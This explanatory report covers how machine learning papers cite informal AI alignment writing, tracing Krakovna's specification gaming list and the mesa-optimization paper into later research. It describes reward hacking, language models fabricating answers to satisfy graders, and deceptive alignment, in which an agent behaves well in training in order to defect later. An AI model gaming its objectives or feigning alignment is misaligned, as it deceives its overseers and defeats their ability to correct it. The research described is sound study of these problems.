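# Informal AI alignment writing that machine learning papers cite

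## What is informal alignment writing, and how can one tell whether machine learning cites it?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. Much of its literature has never gone through a journal or a conference. Researchers publish arguments, definitions, lists and small experiments on discussion forums, personal blogs and their employers' websites, or in shared documents. Informal writing here means work that first appeared in one of those places without peer review.

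Academic machine learning researchers post their papers to arXiv, a moderated public archive, and submit them to yearly conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, where reviewers judge each paper before the conference decides whether to accept it. A paper made public before review, or without it, is called a preprint, and it may have had no more outside scrutiny than a forum post. But a preprint has a standard form: a PDF with a title, named authors, an abstract and a list of references. This form strongly affects whether anyone can count the citations.

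Machine learning papers often cite a handful of informal alignment pieces, but they seem to cite most others rarely or never. It is hard to measure how often they cite each piece.

### Where the writing appears

LessWrong is a public discussion site, founded in 2009, whose members write about reasoning, science and AI and vote on each other's posts. The Alignment Forum opened in 2018 on the same software and database, with a much narrower membership. Its designers wanted newcomers to be able to take part while established researchers kept room for specialist discussion, according to *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of alignment.

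Anything posted on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong, but a LessWrong post reaches the forum only if someone decides it should. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, written in 2021, 50 to 100 members can post without review. Everyone else's submissions stay on LessWrong while they wait in a queue, and the forum accepts or rejects them within three days. Reviewers judge whether a post suits the forum, and nobody is required to verify its claims before it goes up. Readers criticize posts afterwards, in comments and votes.

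The founders of the AI Alignment Forum chose a forum because it offers immediate publication, ratings from many readers and easy sharing, though they thought journals and conferences might once have been the best way to organise a young field. By 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments. These make up a large share of the field's output. *A descriptive not prescriptive overview of current AI* analysed a collection of alignment texts from 2022, and the Alignment Forum and arXiv were the collection's two largest sources that did not duplicate one another.

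The rest is scattered, and the code behind that collection, *alignment research dataset*, has separate collectors for personal blogs, a newsletter, e-books, audio transcripts and a folder of shared documents. Laboratories also publish on their own websites. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, for example, is a series of long web articles on the inner workings of language models. Some researchers also want a more conventional outlet, and the organisers of *An Alignment Journal* have announced plans for a philanthropically funded journal with an editorial board from the field.

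### How a citation comes to be counted

Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, two free search services for academic work, publish citation counts produced by software. A crawler fetches a paper, and a parser finds its reference list and splits it into entries. A matching program then compares each entry with the service's existing records and adds one to the citation count of the work that matches.

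Citation tracking can fail at any stage for a forum post. The citing author may link to the post in a footnote but omit it from the reference list, where the parser looks. The entry may list a username as the author or the site's name as the title. The citation service may also have no record of the post.

Semantic Scholar, run by the Allen Institute for AI, held 205 million papers and 2.4 billion citation links as of January 2023. It draws on more than 50 sources. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) lists among them Crossref (the non-profit that registers DOIs, the permanent identifiers of published articles), arXiv, academic publishers under negotiated agreements, and the institute's own web crawler. The service links references by approximately matching titles and authors. A forum post normally has no DOI or publisher, so it probably enters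 the database mainly through the crawler, and its absence is weak evidence of how many people read it.

Google Scholar covers more sources, though its published rules do not favour forums. Its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* require that a site consist mainly of scholarly articles, and exclude magazine articles and editorials. Each article needs its own web address. The page should also carry metadata tags, which are hidden code that gives the title, author and publication date in a fixed format. If any of the three is missing, the software ignores the tags and infers the details from the page layout. If it infers them incorrectly, correct references in other papers fail to match the record.

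Google Scholar can also show a citation count for a work that its crawler has not found online. According to its *Search Help*, these results are labeled "[citation]". A post that many papers cite may appear in the index only as a record of this kind, built from the citing papers' bibliographies. If those bibliographies spell the title or the author differently, the post may have several records, each with part of the total count.

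Merging is meant to prevent this. According to *Publisher Support*, Google Scholar groups the preprint, conference paper and journal version of a work and pools their citations. *Accurate bibliographic metadata and google scholar* notes that it can do so even when the copies have different addresses and formats, provided the text is very similar. The grouping does not always seem to work for alignment material. In the comments on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a 2026 LessWrong post, a former member of the team behind the Transformer Circuits Thread said they had overlooked the arXiv copies of its reports because those copies had almost no citations. The commenter did not name the index, but the most likely explanation is that other papers cite the web versions and that the index did not merge the two.

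That post also shows how the gap perpetuates itself. Its author began with about 350 AI safety papers, collected roughly 8,000 more that cited at least three of them, and had the language model Claude read the 3,000 or so that it confidently classed as safety work. The author acknowledged that this procedure under-represents blog posts and anything else without an arXiv version. Someone who maps the field by following citations will find few forum posts and so have fewer to cite.

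The same loss occurs in careful academic studies. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, extracted 132,913 citations from 1,746 papers at three 2025 language-processing conferences. They tried to match each citation to a record in Dimensions, a commercial bibliographic database, first by DOI and then by title. About 13% had no match, and the researchers dropped them from the later analysis. They do not report what these citations were, but posts and web essays are more likely than journal articles to be among them, because they have no DOI and often no record in the database.

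Authors can fix some of these problems themselves. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist whose long pieces on AI and statistics appear only on his own site, got them into Google Scholar by adding about ten lines of metadata, which he copied from the physicist Michael Nielsen's pages. He says he does not know which of the lines are necessary. He also occasionally goes through the index by hand, checking each hit for his name and merging duplicate records of the same work. His site does not consist mainly of journal articles, so Google either applies its rule about scholarly content loosely or counts his essays as scholarship.

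Google Scholar began listing some posts from the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, although the forum had not sought this. Users noticed that the listed titles were often wrong. One suggested that Google had found the posts through citations in academic papers, and another blamed the titles on missing metadata. A developer considered adding the metadata tags to every post but worried that Google would treat this as spam, since most of the forum's content is not academic and many of its members write under pseudonyms. A user with experience in search optimisation told him that the algorithm would sort it out, which seems inconsistent with Google's published criteria. The same user found about 48 listed posts by searching for the site's address, but this count is unreliable because, according to Google Scholar, such searches cover only the primary version of each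 work and estimate the total from a small part of the index.

LessWrong users have had a similar conversation. One proposed that the site generate a ready-made reference for every post, as the mathematics question-and-answer site MathOverflow does. Someone replied that this was the easy part and would be much less useful unless Google Scholar also indexed the posts. Another user, who was writing a dissertation on AI and law, asked how to justify citing LessWrong at all, a problem that metadata would not solve. The advice was to justify each post individually, since some are comparable to news sources and others to academic papers without peer review or to textbook chapters.

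Even a work with a clean bibliographic record has no single citation count. Researchers who check scientific evidence for lawsuits compared the main databases in an article published by Information Today, a trade publisher for librarians, and concluded that counts differ because each service searches a different body of literature. Counts can also fall. Google Scholar reflects what its crawler currently finds on the web, so a citation disappears when the citing paper goes offline or changes format. It also offers no bulk access to its records, so someone has to look up each count. A citation count should therefore always be given with the name of the index and the date. Without them, it can show little more than whether a work is cited often or rarely.

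### What a citation is for

Even a correct count gives every citation equal weight. Citation function is the purpose a citation serves in the citing paper; *Adapting Pretrained Language Models for Citation Classification via Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning (2025)* defines it as the author's motive for citing. In *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field*, Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2016) distinguished seven functions: background, motivation, use of data or methods, extension, continuation of the same authors' work, comparison or contrast, and suggestions for future research. They also recorded whether each citation was essential to understanding the citing paper's contribution or only placed the paper in a wider context.

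Two trained annotators labelled each of 1,969 citations from language-processing papers. They classed 1,021 as background and 365 as use, and judged 98% of the use citations essential but none of the background ones. The team had sought out examples of the rarer functions, so the 52% share for background doesn't show how common such citations normally are. Liu and colleagues recently found a similar share, with 60% of citations only mentioning the cited work, 21% supporting the citing paper's claims or approach, and 19% setting up a contrast. A language model labelled those citations, and its agreement with the majority of three human annotators was moderate.

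Suppose that one forum post argues that future AI systems might hide their intentions, and 100 papers cite it in their opening paragraph, in a bracket with four other works. A second post describes a way to measure how often a chatbot abandons a correct answer when the user objects, and 20 papers use it in their experiments. A citation index would rank the first post higher, with five times as many citations. But if the papers dropped these citations, the 100 would lose a few words each, while the 20 would each lose the basis of an experiment. At the rates Jurgens and colleagues found, about 20 citations of the second post would be essential and none of the first.

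The 100 mentions show that authors know the post, or at least know that people in their position cite it, but not that the post changed what anyone did.

Standard schemes for classifying citations fit informal alignment writing imperfectly, because much of what other researchers have taken from it is vocabulary. Liu and colleagues count citations for definitions as mere mentions, along with general acknowledgements. But a paper that takes its central concept from a forum post and builds a test for it depends heavily on the post. For informal alignment writing, it makes more sense to ask whether the cited work supplies a method, a definition, an example, a motivation or passing background.

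Software can only partly sort citations by purpose. Semantic Scholar labels each citation as background, method or comparison of results. The classifier that Jurgens and colleagues built scored 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.33 for always guessing "background". It misclassified one sentence that describes ImageNet, a large image database, and looks like background. The sentence before it shows that the researchers had built their own dataset from ImageNet. So someone generally has to read the surrounding text to know why a work is cited.

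### A base rate from outside AI

Scholars in other fields cite blogs too. The London School of Economics (LSE) hosts a group of edited academic blogs and has measured how often scholars cite them. *How do LSE blogs impact the academic sphere* (Arrebola, 2017) reports that by June 2017, more than 800 journal articles or books in Scopus, a subscription database of academic publications, had cited an LSE post, and the number was growing every year. The school's blog on research impact had the most citations, over 200. More than 80% of the citing works came from the social sciences.

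Those totals are small when spread over individual posts. Arrebola's example of a post that scholars had cited repeatedly, a 2011 piece on how academics use Twitter, had six citations. He worked for the project assessing the blogs' impact, so he had no reason to pick a weak example. He does not give the total number of posts, so the 800 cannot be turned into a rate. Still, the blogs drew more than seven million views in 2016 and had a university's name and professional editors behind them. By comparison, an informal piece on alignment with even a few dozen citations is unusual. The comparison is loose, since Scopus, Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar cover different literatures, and social scientists in 2017 may have cited the web less freely than machine learning researchers do now.

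Arrebola also interviewed scholars who had cited LSE posts repeatedly. Several said they read the blogs only occasionally, and most heard of posts through Twitter or word of mouth. Most did not consider a post a substitute for a journal article. One said that a post needs its context explained because it lacks peer review, though he rated the LSE blogs above most others.

Some had nonetheless cited a post when a matching journal article existed. One political scientist cited his own posts as "glorified footnotes", where he could go further than the published study. A geographer was waiting for a large project's findings to appear in print, and for a while he could get them only from the blog.

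## How did a spreadsheet of AI systems gaming their objectives become a standard reference?

Many papers on reward hacking refer readers to a public spreadsheet, usually by citing an essay that links to it. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, published the spreadsheet on 2 April 2018 with a short post, *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), on her personal blog, and copied the post to LessWrong. Each row describes an AI system that met its designers' stated objective without doing what they wanted.

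Many of the systems come from reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward for its actions. Others come from evolutionary algorithms, which mutate a population of candidate solutions and keep the ones that score best.

### Several lists become one

Researchers had told stories about AI systems gaming their objectives for decades, and by early 2018 a few people were writing them down. Gwern Branwen kept a collection on a page about an often-repeated story in which a neural network seems to recognise tanks but has actually learned to recognise the weather. He regards that story as an urban legend and wanted better examples. Alex Irpan, a reinforcement learning researcher, included several in a February 2018 essay on how hard the method is to use. Joel Lehman and many colleagues had just posted *The Surprising Creativity of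 Digital Evolution* (2018), a paper of anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms.

Krakovna merged these into what she called a master list, which started with 30 entries. According to the copy of her post in *specification gaming examples database*, a page on the third-party reference site Longterm Wiki, she thanked the AI researcher Catherine Olsson for further examples and Peter Vamplew, whose own robot has a row in the list, for help in writing clearer descriptions.

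The post invited readers to submit missing cases through an online form. Krakovna decides whether each submission fits her definition and edits its summary. Each row has fields for a title, a description, any video or picture, the people who reported the behaviour, the original source, and whoever brought it to the list. In one saved copy with 62 rows, none newer than 2021, 12 rows credit Lehman's paper, 10 credit Branwen, and four credit an anonymous user of the form.

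The form had brought in 20 new examples by the time Krakovna reviewed her own post for LessWrong's retrospective on 2018, which announced its results in January 2020. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an essay on DeepMind's website from that April, put the total at around 60. The most recent published count seems to be over 70 in October 2023, from a footnote in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023). The list doubled in its first two years and then gained only about ten rows in the next three and a half.

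### The boat and the bug

The spreadsheet's best-known row comes from *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, a 2016 essay by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, on the company's website. Their team had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players understand that the goal is to finish ahead of the other boats, but the agent was rewarded with the game's score, which a boat earns by hitting targets along the course. The team had assumed that a high score would mean good racing.

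The agent instead circled in a lagoon, timing its laps to hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeat this figure in *AI Finds A Way*, a new collection of such anecdotes that quotes the OpenAI essay at length. They add that nobody could have predicted the failure from the reward function alone. Circling would not have scored so well if the targets had stayed down once hit or the course had had no lagoon.

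In the 2020 essay, Krakovna and her co-authors classed the boat race as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for intermediate steps toward a goal. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell had worked out in 1999 when such rewards are safe. Their method assigns every state of the game a number Φ, its potential, and rewards the agent by Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) for each move. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, these rewards add up to zero around any loop, so a boat gains nothing from them by returning to its starting point. The points for hitting targets don't cancel out this way, so the boat gains more on every lap.

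Qbert is an arcade game in which a character hops around a pyramid of cubes. In 2018, researchers ran an evolutionary algorithm on the game, and the algorithm found a bug. For a reason the researchers said they did not know, the game failed to move on to the second round, the platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million within the time limit.

Krakovna used these two rows in her review to separate reward gaming from reward tampering. The boat race is reward gaming because the game correctly applied a badly chosen scoring rule. In Qbert the agent exploited a fault in the software that implemented the rule, which she called reward tampering. She noted that nobody had a real example of an agent taking control of the reward channel itself, probably because the agents of the time had too few actions available.

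A few months later, she and her co-authors divided the categories differently. In the essay they treat exploited simulator bugs as a separate class and keep "reward tampering" for an agent that alters the stored or remembered form of its objective, which the Qbert agent did not do. Their examples of reward tampering are an AI system that hijacks the computer holding its reward signal, and a traffic system that nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach.

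The first comment under the blog post objected to the word "gaming" because it suggests a system that knows what the user wants and decides to go against it. Dharna and colleagues make a similar point about game-playing agents, which were only maximising the feedback they received. The objection seems right for a boat-racing program, but it doesn't affect Krakovna's definition, which mentions only the specification and the outcome. It is weaker for recent language models. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, describe models that write in their reasoning that they could score well on a task whose description is missing.

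### Krakovna's own explanation

In her review, Krakovna said she had not expected so many people to use the list. She thought it spread because it was fun, standardised, up to date, comprehensive and collaborative. She had seen many people post their favourite rows on Twitter. The common format made the list easier to refer to, and she thought people who had contributed a row felt some ownership of the whole list. She had spent around 10 hours in total making and maintaining it, because other people had already found and summarised most of the examples.

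She also argued that a list of cases is more persuasive than a single one. Someone who hears about one case tends to reply that the designer can just close that loophole, and each loophole does look obvious in hindsight. But after 50 of them, the listener finds it hard to believe that a careful designer would have thought of every one, and becomes more willing to accept that the problem needs a general solution.

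The list is good evidence that objectives can fail in many ways, but weak evidence of how often they fail. Its entries go back to the early 1980s, and nobody has counted the training runs from the same period that went as planned. The 2020 essay, unlike the review, calls these behaviours common, which the list can't establish.

The explanation of why the list spread comes from the person who made it. Other LessWrong users confirmed parts of it. One used to make up examples in conversation, unsure whether anything like them had happened, and now had real ones with sources. Another enjoyed the examples but did not rate the post as important, because the behaviour seemed too obvious for anyone to need convincing. These users belonged to the forum where the post had already succeeded, so their comments are weak evidence of why outsiders took it up. The list also had all five properties at once,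 so its history alone cannot separate their effects.

### Which object do papers cite?

Three documents are candidates for the standard reference: the spreadsheet, the 2018 post that introduced it, and the essay of 21 April 2020. Krakovna wrote the essay with eight colleagues, at least three of whom (Jan Leike, Ramana Kumar and Matthew Rahtz) had already contributed rows to the spreadsheet. The essay opens with a one-sentence definition, describes four real cases and the mistakes behind them, and cites the spreadsheet as a larger body of evidence. Besides the boat race, the cases are a robot arm that flipped over a Lego brick it should have stacked, a simulated hand that hovered in front of the camera so that it appeared to hold an object, and a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid.

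Academic papers have settled on citing the essay. Judging by their wording, nine papers from 2022 to 2026 that credit Krakovna's work on the subject all cite it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), by Joar Skalse and three co-authors, lists the essay with no publisher or web address. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark of reward gaming in AI agents, and *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) list it under two different addresses on DeepMind's site. The title and authors' names are the same throughout, so a citation index has a fair chance of counting these as citations of one work.

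Some of these papers describe the spreadsheet but cite the essay. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a long introduction to the field, cites the essay for the sentence "A widely used catalog of specification-gaming examples documents dozens of real cases", but the essay documents four.

Other papers cite the essay and the spreadsheet separately. The survey *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) and the 2023 evidence review both list the essay in their references and link to the spreadsheet in a footnote. Footnote links like these probably don't add to citation counts. The evidence review also cites "Krakovna, 2020", with no co-authors, for the boat race. That could be a mistaken citation of the essay, and a citation index might well count it as a separate work.

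Nine papers are too few to estimate a rate, but forum members cite the list differently. About a dozen later LessWrong posts, three of them from 2026, link to the forum's copy of *Specification gaming examples in AI*.

Krakovna herself directed academic readers to the essay. A note at the top of her blog post now recommends it as the more detailed introduction, and the spreadsheet also links to it. The essay is easier to cite than a spreadsheet because it has a date, a conventional list of authors and a sentence to quote, and DeepMind's name may have helped. Within about two months of the essay's publication, *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* had summarised it for readers outside technical AI.

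### What the citing papers take from it

Several papers take the term "specification gaming" from Krakovna et al. (2020). Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues open their paper with "Specification gaming (Krakovna et al., 2020), sometimes called reward hacking", and Dharna and colleagues introduce a chapter with "Reward hacking, also known as specification gaming (Krakovna et al., 2020)". Both use the citation to define the term.

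Papers that cite the spreadsheet sometimes change its definition of gaming. Most entries in Krakovna's spreadsheet describe systems that exploited their objective during training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues study language models after training, when an evaluation scores their work on a task. The behavior is clearly similar, but their experiments needed a new definition, so they count an action as gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation.

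*Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) credits Krakovna and her co-authors with "the most comprehensive treatment of specification gaming in AI systems", a description that fits the spreadsheet better than their short essay. The paper repeats the essay's opening definition almost word for word, then uses it to show what is new about its own problem, in which training combines different kinds of user dissatisfaction into one signal, so the system cannot tell why it lost reward.

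*The AI Risk Spectrum* cites the spreadsheet for examples. The survey mentions a Tetris program that pauses the game forever to avoid losing and a rail-network planner that prevents crashes by stopping all the trains, then points in a footnote to "A long list of observed examples of specification gaming". The sentence from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly refers to many real cases to support the claim that reward hacking is a practical problem.

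Examples also change as people repeat them. A caption in *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes the boat as scoring higher than any human player, and credits both OpenAI's essay and Krakovna's. OpenAI had reported an average score 20% higher than that of human players, so some people may have beaten the agent, and Krakovna's 2020 essay doesn't compare the boat with humans.

Of the six citations, the one in the 2023 evidence review relies most on the list. The review quotes the definition in full and also cites the collection as evidence of "many empirical examples of specification gaming in AI systems". It finds that most of the clear cases come from toy environments, that some deployed systems have caused harm, and that no case so far had been catastrophic. It concludes that AI systems will game their specifications to some degree, and that there is no direct evidence of catastrophe.

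These papers would lose less without the reference than one might expect for a standard work. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues would need another source for a term, but their experiments would not change. The survey would lose only a footnote. The evidence review would have to gather its own cases, which would take real work. Only *Semantic Reward Collapse* would lack a concept that its argument depends on, and it could take one from Skalse and his co-authors, who formally defined reward hacking in 2022. Under their definition, a reward function is hackable if optimising it can lower the reward the designer really cares about.

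### Similar anecdotes, published as a paper

Lehman's collection is a useful comparison because it overlaps with the list and went through journal review. Lehman and his colleagues sent a call to the evolutionary computation and artificial life mailing lists. They received 90 submissions, chose 32 anecdotes, sorted them into four categories and made the contributors co-authors. The contributors had seen the events themselves, and the paper describes the result as fact-checked. It reached arXiv in March 2018, a few weeks before Krakovna's post. The journal *Artificial Life* published the final version, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, in May 2020, with 53 authors.

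Krakovna checks whether a case fits the definition, and the list relies on its sources for everything else. Some of those sources are weak. The row about a Roomba robot vacuum that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumper sensors on its back is based on a tweet that reached the list through a Tumblr blog. Another, about an algorithm that worked out image labels from where the images were stored on a hard drive, is based on a comment on the discussion site Hacker News. Most rows give a paper or a technical write-up, so a careful author can follow the link and judge the case.

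The links may also reduce how often the list is cited, because researchers can use them to find the original papers and cite only those. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), by Pan and colleagues, reviews earlier cases of reward hacking, including agents that run endlessly from their pursuers in a hide-and-seek game, an agent that loops for small rewards in the Atari game Elevator Action, and agents that exploit learned rewards in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Pong. The list has a row for each of these cases, and the passage cites the original paper every time, which is good scholarly practice. The paper doesn't show whether Pan and colleagues found any of the cases through the list.

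A University of Colorado research directory shows 113 citations for Lehman's journal article, without naming the index or dating the count. There is no matching figure for Krakovna's list, probably because the spreadsheet has no record of its own and most citations go to the essay, so the two can't be ranked. One paper, by Dharna and colleagues, cites both Lehman's article and Krakovna's essay. It describes its collection as a sequel to Lehman's and follows the same method of first-hand accounts. It cites the essay for the term and to support general claims about reinforcement learning. In Jurgens and colleagues' categories of citation, it extends Lehman's article and mostly uses the essay as background.

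The sequel brings the two efforts together, with Lehman, his earlier co-author Jeff Clune, and Krakovna among its six authors. It has 26 anecdotes from the work of over 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented, and its authors checked the historical accuracy of the rest. They also set up a public repository where readers can submit more, much as Krakovna had done with her form. They mostly leave out staged tests of whether a model will blackmail or deceive someone, because they want behaviour that surprised researchers who were working on something else.

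### Has anyone used the list as data?

It is hard to find a paper that treats the spreadsheet's rows as a dataset by categorising them, sampling from them or turning them into tests, though people have proposed this. Soon after the post appeared, a LessWrong commenter suggested using the list to extend existing work on how measures fail when people or machines optimise for them.

The spreadsheet's rows are hard to use in experiments. Each has a description and a link but usually no code to rerun, and many of the systems are decades old. Only one of the 62 rows in the saved copy concerns a language model, a text generator whose reward had the wrong sign because of a programming error. Measuring how often a current model games its objective requires a repeatable situation in which the model can cheat and a rule for detecting when it does.

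Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues therefore built eight settings of their own. In one, a model has to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty, and the grader only checks that every task has an answer in the right format. The model games the specification if it makes up an answer without saying the description is missing. In another, the model acts as a customer service agent and should send every customer a link for rating the conversation. The researchers measure how much more often it leaves out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones.

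They found gaming in most of the settings for every frontier model they tested, with the highest rates in Grok 4 and the lowest in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. They also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and found that this training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. A collection of anecdotes could not have shown how often gaming happens or what causes it.

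Taxonomies have come closer to using the list. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) builds on earlier work on specification gaming to sort reward hacking into six categories, each with an automatic detector. It illustrates one category with the boat race and the paused Tetris game, which are both on the list, but the categories do not come from an analysis of the list's entries.

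The boat race did become a test, but before the list existed. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) included a boat race on a three-by-three grid in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small environments for testing agents, as an example of what they called reward gaming. Krakovna was one of the eight authors, so she had worked on the problem experimentally about four months before she published the spreadsheet.

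Krakovna's own work is the clearest case of the spreadsheet's examples being used in research. She wrote in her review that they had helped her clarify the distinction between reward gaming and reward tampering, which she did by asking which category a given case belonged to. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which she later co-wrote, describes a related problem, in which systems pursue the wrong goal even though the designer specified the right one. That problem now has its own public list of examples, and the specification gaming spreadsheet links to it.

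## How did the idea of mesa-optimization travel from a forum sequence into research on transformers?

A system trained on the right reward can still learn the wrong goal if that goal earns the same reward during training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) described how this could happen and coined the term "mesa-optimization" for the process behind it. Researchers who study transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, have since adopted the term but only part of the theory.

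### Five posts and a paper

*Risks from Learned Optimization* was posted on the Alignment Forum as a sequence, the forum's name for a linked series of posts, beginning on 31 May 2019. The arXiv paper followed on 5 June. Evan Hubinger, who posted the sequence under the username evhub, describes it as a version of the paper, with each of the five posts matching one section (evhub, 2019). So the work was a paper from the start, whereas some other forum writing began as rough posts that were later developed into papers.

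Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse contributed equally to the paper, and Scott Garrabrant was the fifth author. MIRI supported the research. The paper has an abstract, more than 30 references and a glossary. The glossary defines each new term in a sentence or two, which makes the paper easy to cite for a definition.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" has no experiments. It expects mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and suggests that producing it sooner would require an artificial setup. It also expresses doubt that anyone could check the result, since nobody had a precise general definition of an optimizer and researchers could see little of what happens inside a neural network.

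### An optimizer inside an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. Good results alone don't make something an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching.

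Gradient descent, the usual algorithm for training a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its score. The paper calls the training algorithm the base optimizer and the score the base objective. If the trained network also runs a search, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and picking one, it is a mesa-optimizer, and whatever it uses to rank the plans is its mesa-objective.

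"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", because a meta-optimizer works one level above the base optimizer and a mesa-optimizer one level below. The paper replaced the earlier term "optimization daemon" because that term came from debates about humans and evolution and made the phenomenon sound like a person. The newer word is neutral enough for a technical paper, which probably helped it spread, though no one seems to have tested this.

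Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective. The base optimizer selects weights only by how well the resulting behaviour scores, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same actions during training get the same score.

The paper illustrates this with an agent that learns to find doors in mazes. Every door in training is red, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. An agent whose objective is to reach red things would earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it would navigate skilfully to the red objects. The paper calls such an agent pseudo-aligned. A robustly aligned agent would go to a blue door.

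Inner alignment means matching the mesa-objective to the base objective, and outer alignment means matching the base objective to what the programmers want. The boat that circled for points in CoastRunners is a failure of outer alignment, because the points were a poor measure of racing. The agent that looks for red things would be a failure of inner alignment, because the reward for reaching doors was correct.

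*Risks from Learned Optimization* also compares training to evolution, which selected organisms for passing on their genes. Human brains plan and search, but most people don't care how common their genes become, and some choose to have no children. A footnote says the analogy is meant only to explain the concepts and would not survive close scrutiny.

### When would training produce one?

"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that internal search helps when tasks vary a lot. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose training can apply P bits and the environment comes in N variants, each needing a completely different policy. Building a network that can do x bits of search for itself uses f(x) of those bits. Training divides the rest among the variants, so each variant gets (P − f(x))/N bits from training plus x bits from the network's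 own search. Training should favour the x that makes this sum largest.

For example, suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of internal search takes 50 bits to build. With 10 variants, a network that does no search gets 100 bits of tuning for each one, while a network that uses all 1,000 bits for search ability gets only 20. With 100 variants, the first network gets 10 bits per variant and the second still gets 20, so search is the better use of the bits.

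"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls this a toy model with questionable assumptions. It also argues that training could produce search because a general procedure can be shorter than a list of answers. The instructions for one long maze may take more space than a program that solves any maze, so training that favours simple solutions could find the program even if it only ever uses one maze. Other factors make search less likely. A penalty on computing time favours ready-made rules, and gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of its parts are in place.

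### Why a model might hide its objective

The paper's most worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective behaves well during training because doing so protects that objective from change.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives an example of an agent that starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. The base objective rewards reaching corner A, at the top left, while the agent's own objective is to reach corner B, at the top right, in as many episodes as possible. The agent is trained on only the first two of five episodes. If it goes to B in either of those, training replaces its objective with the base objective, and it goes to A from then on. The agent has an accurate model of these rules.

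An agent that goes straight to B therefore reaches it once. If the agent instead goes to A in both training episodes and then to B three times, it does better by its own measure. Someone who saw only the training episodes could not distinguish this agent from one whose objective really was to reach A.

The argument needs three conditions. The agent's objective must extend past the next change to its weights; otherwise it has no reason to give up anything now. The agent must have some model of the objective that training selects for. It must also expect the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because of something it does. The paper explains why each condition is possible but leaves open how likely each one is. According to the paper, the first would most plausibly arise if the training tasks required planning across episodes.

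They then ask which outcome extensive training would favour. Once an agent behaves perfectly for instrumental reasons, training has little left to correct, so its objective may stop changing. That objective is probably wrong, because many objectives fit the training data and only a few match the base objective everywhere. But an agent that keeps looking for a chance to change its behaviour uses computation that an aligned agent could devote to the task. The authors don't know how large this disadvantage would be, and they call the analysis speculative.

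The paper had two main parts that later researchers could use separately. The first was the claim that training can produce a network that is itself an optimizer. The second was an explanation of why such a network might optimize for the wrong goal.

### The same sum inside a transformer

Language models can learn from examples in their prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. If a prompt contains a few pairs of inputs and outputs and then a new input, the model often gives the right output. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proposed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023, first posted in 2022) that a transformer can learn this way by running gradient descent inside a single pass through the network. They described these transformers as mesa-optimizers and credited Hubinger and his co-authors with the term.

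For example, suppose a model predicts an output by multiplying its input by a single weight w, which starts at 0. The examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the correct weight is 2. The loss is half the sum of the squared differences between the predictions and the correct outputs. At w = 0 both predictions are 0, and the loss is ½(2² + 4²) = 10.

The gradient is the sum of each error multiplied by its input. The errors are 0 − 2 = −2 and 0 − 4 = −4, so the gradient is (−2 × 1) + (−4 × 2) = −10. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−10) = 1.0. The model now predicts 3.0 for an input of 3, where the correct answer is 6, but the loss has fallen from 10 to 2.5.

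An attention layer, the main component of a transformer, can get the same 3.0 without a weight w. A transformer represents its input as a list of vectors called tokens, and attention computes a query, a key and a value from each token. To update one token, the layer multiplies that token's query by the other tokens' keys to get scores, then adds up the other tokens' values weighted by those scores. Ordinary attention first passes the scores through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and sum to one, but linear attention skips this step.

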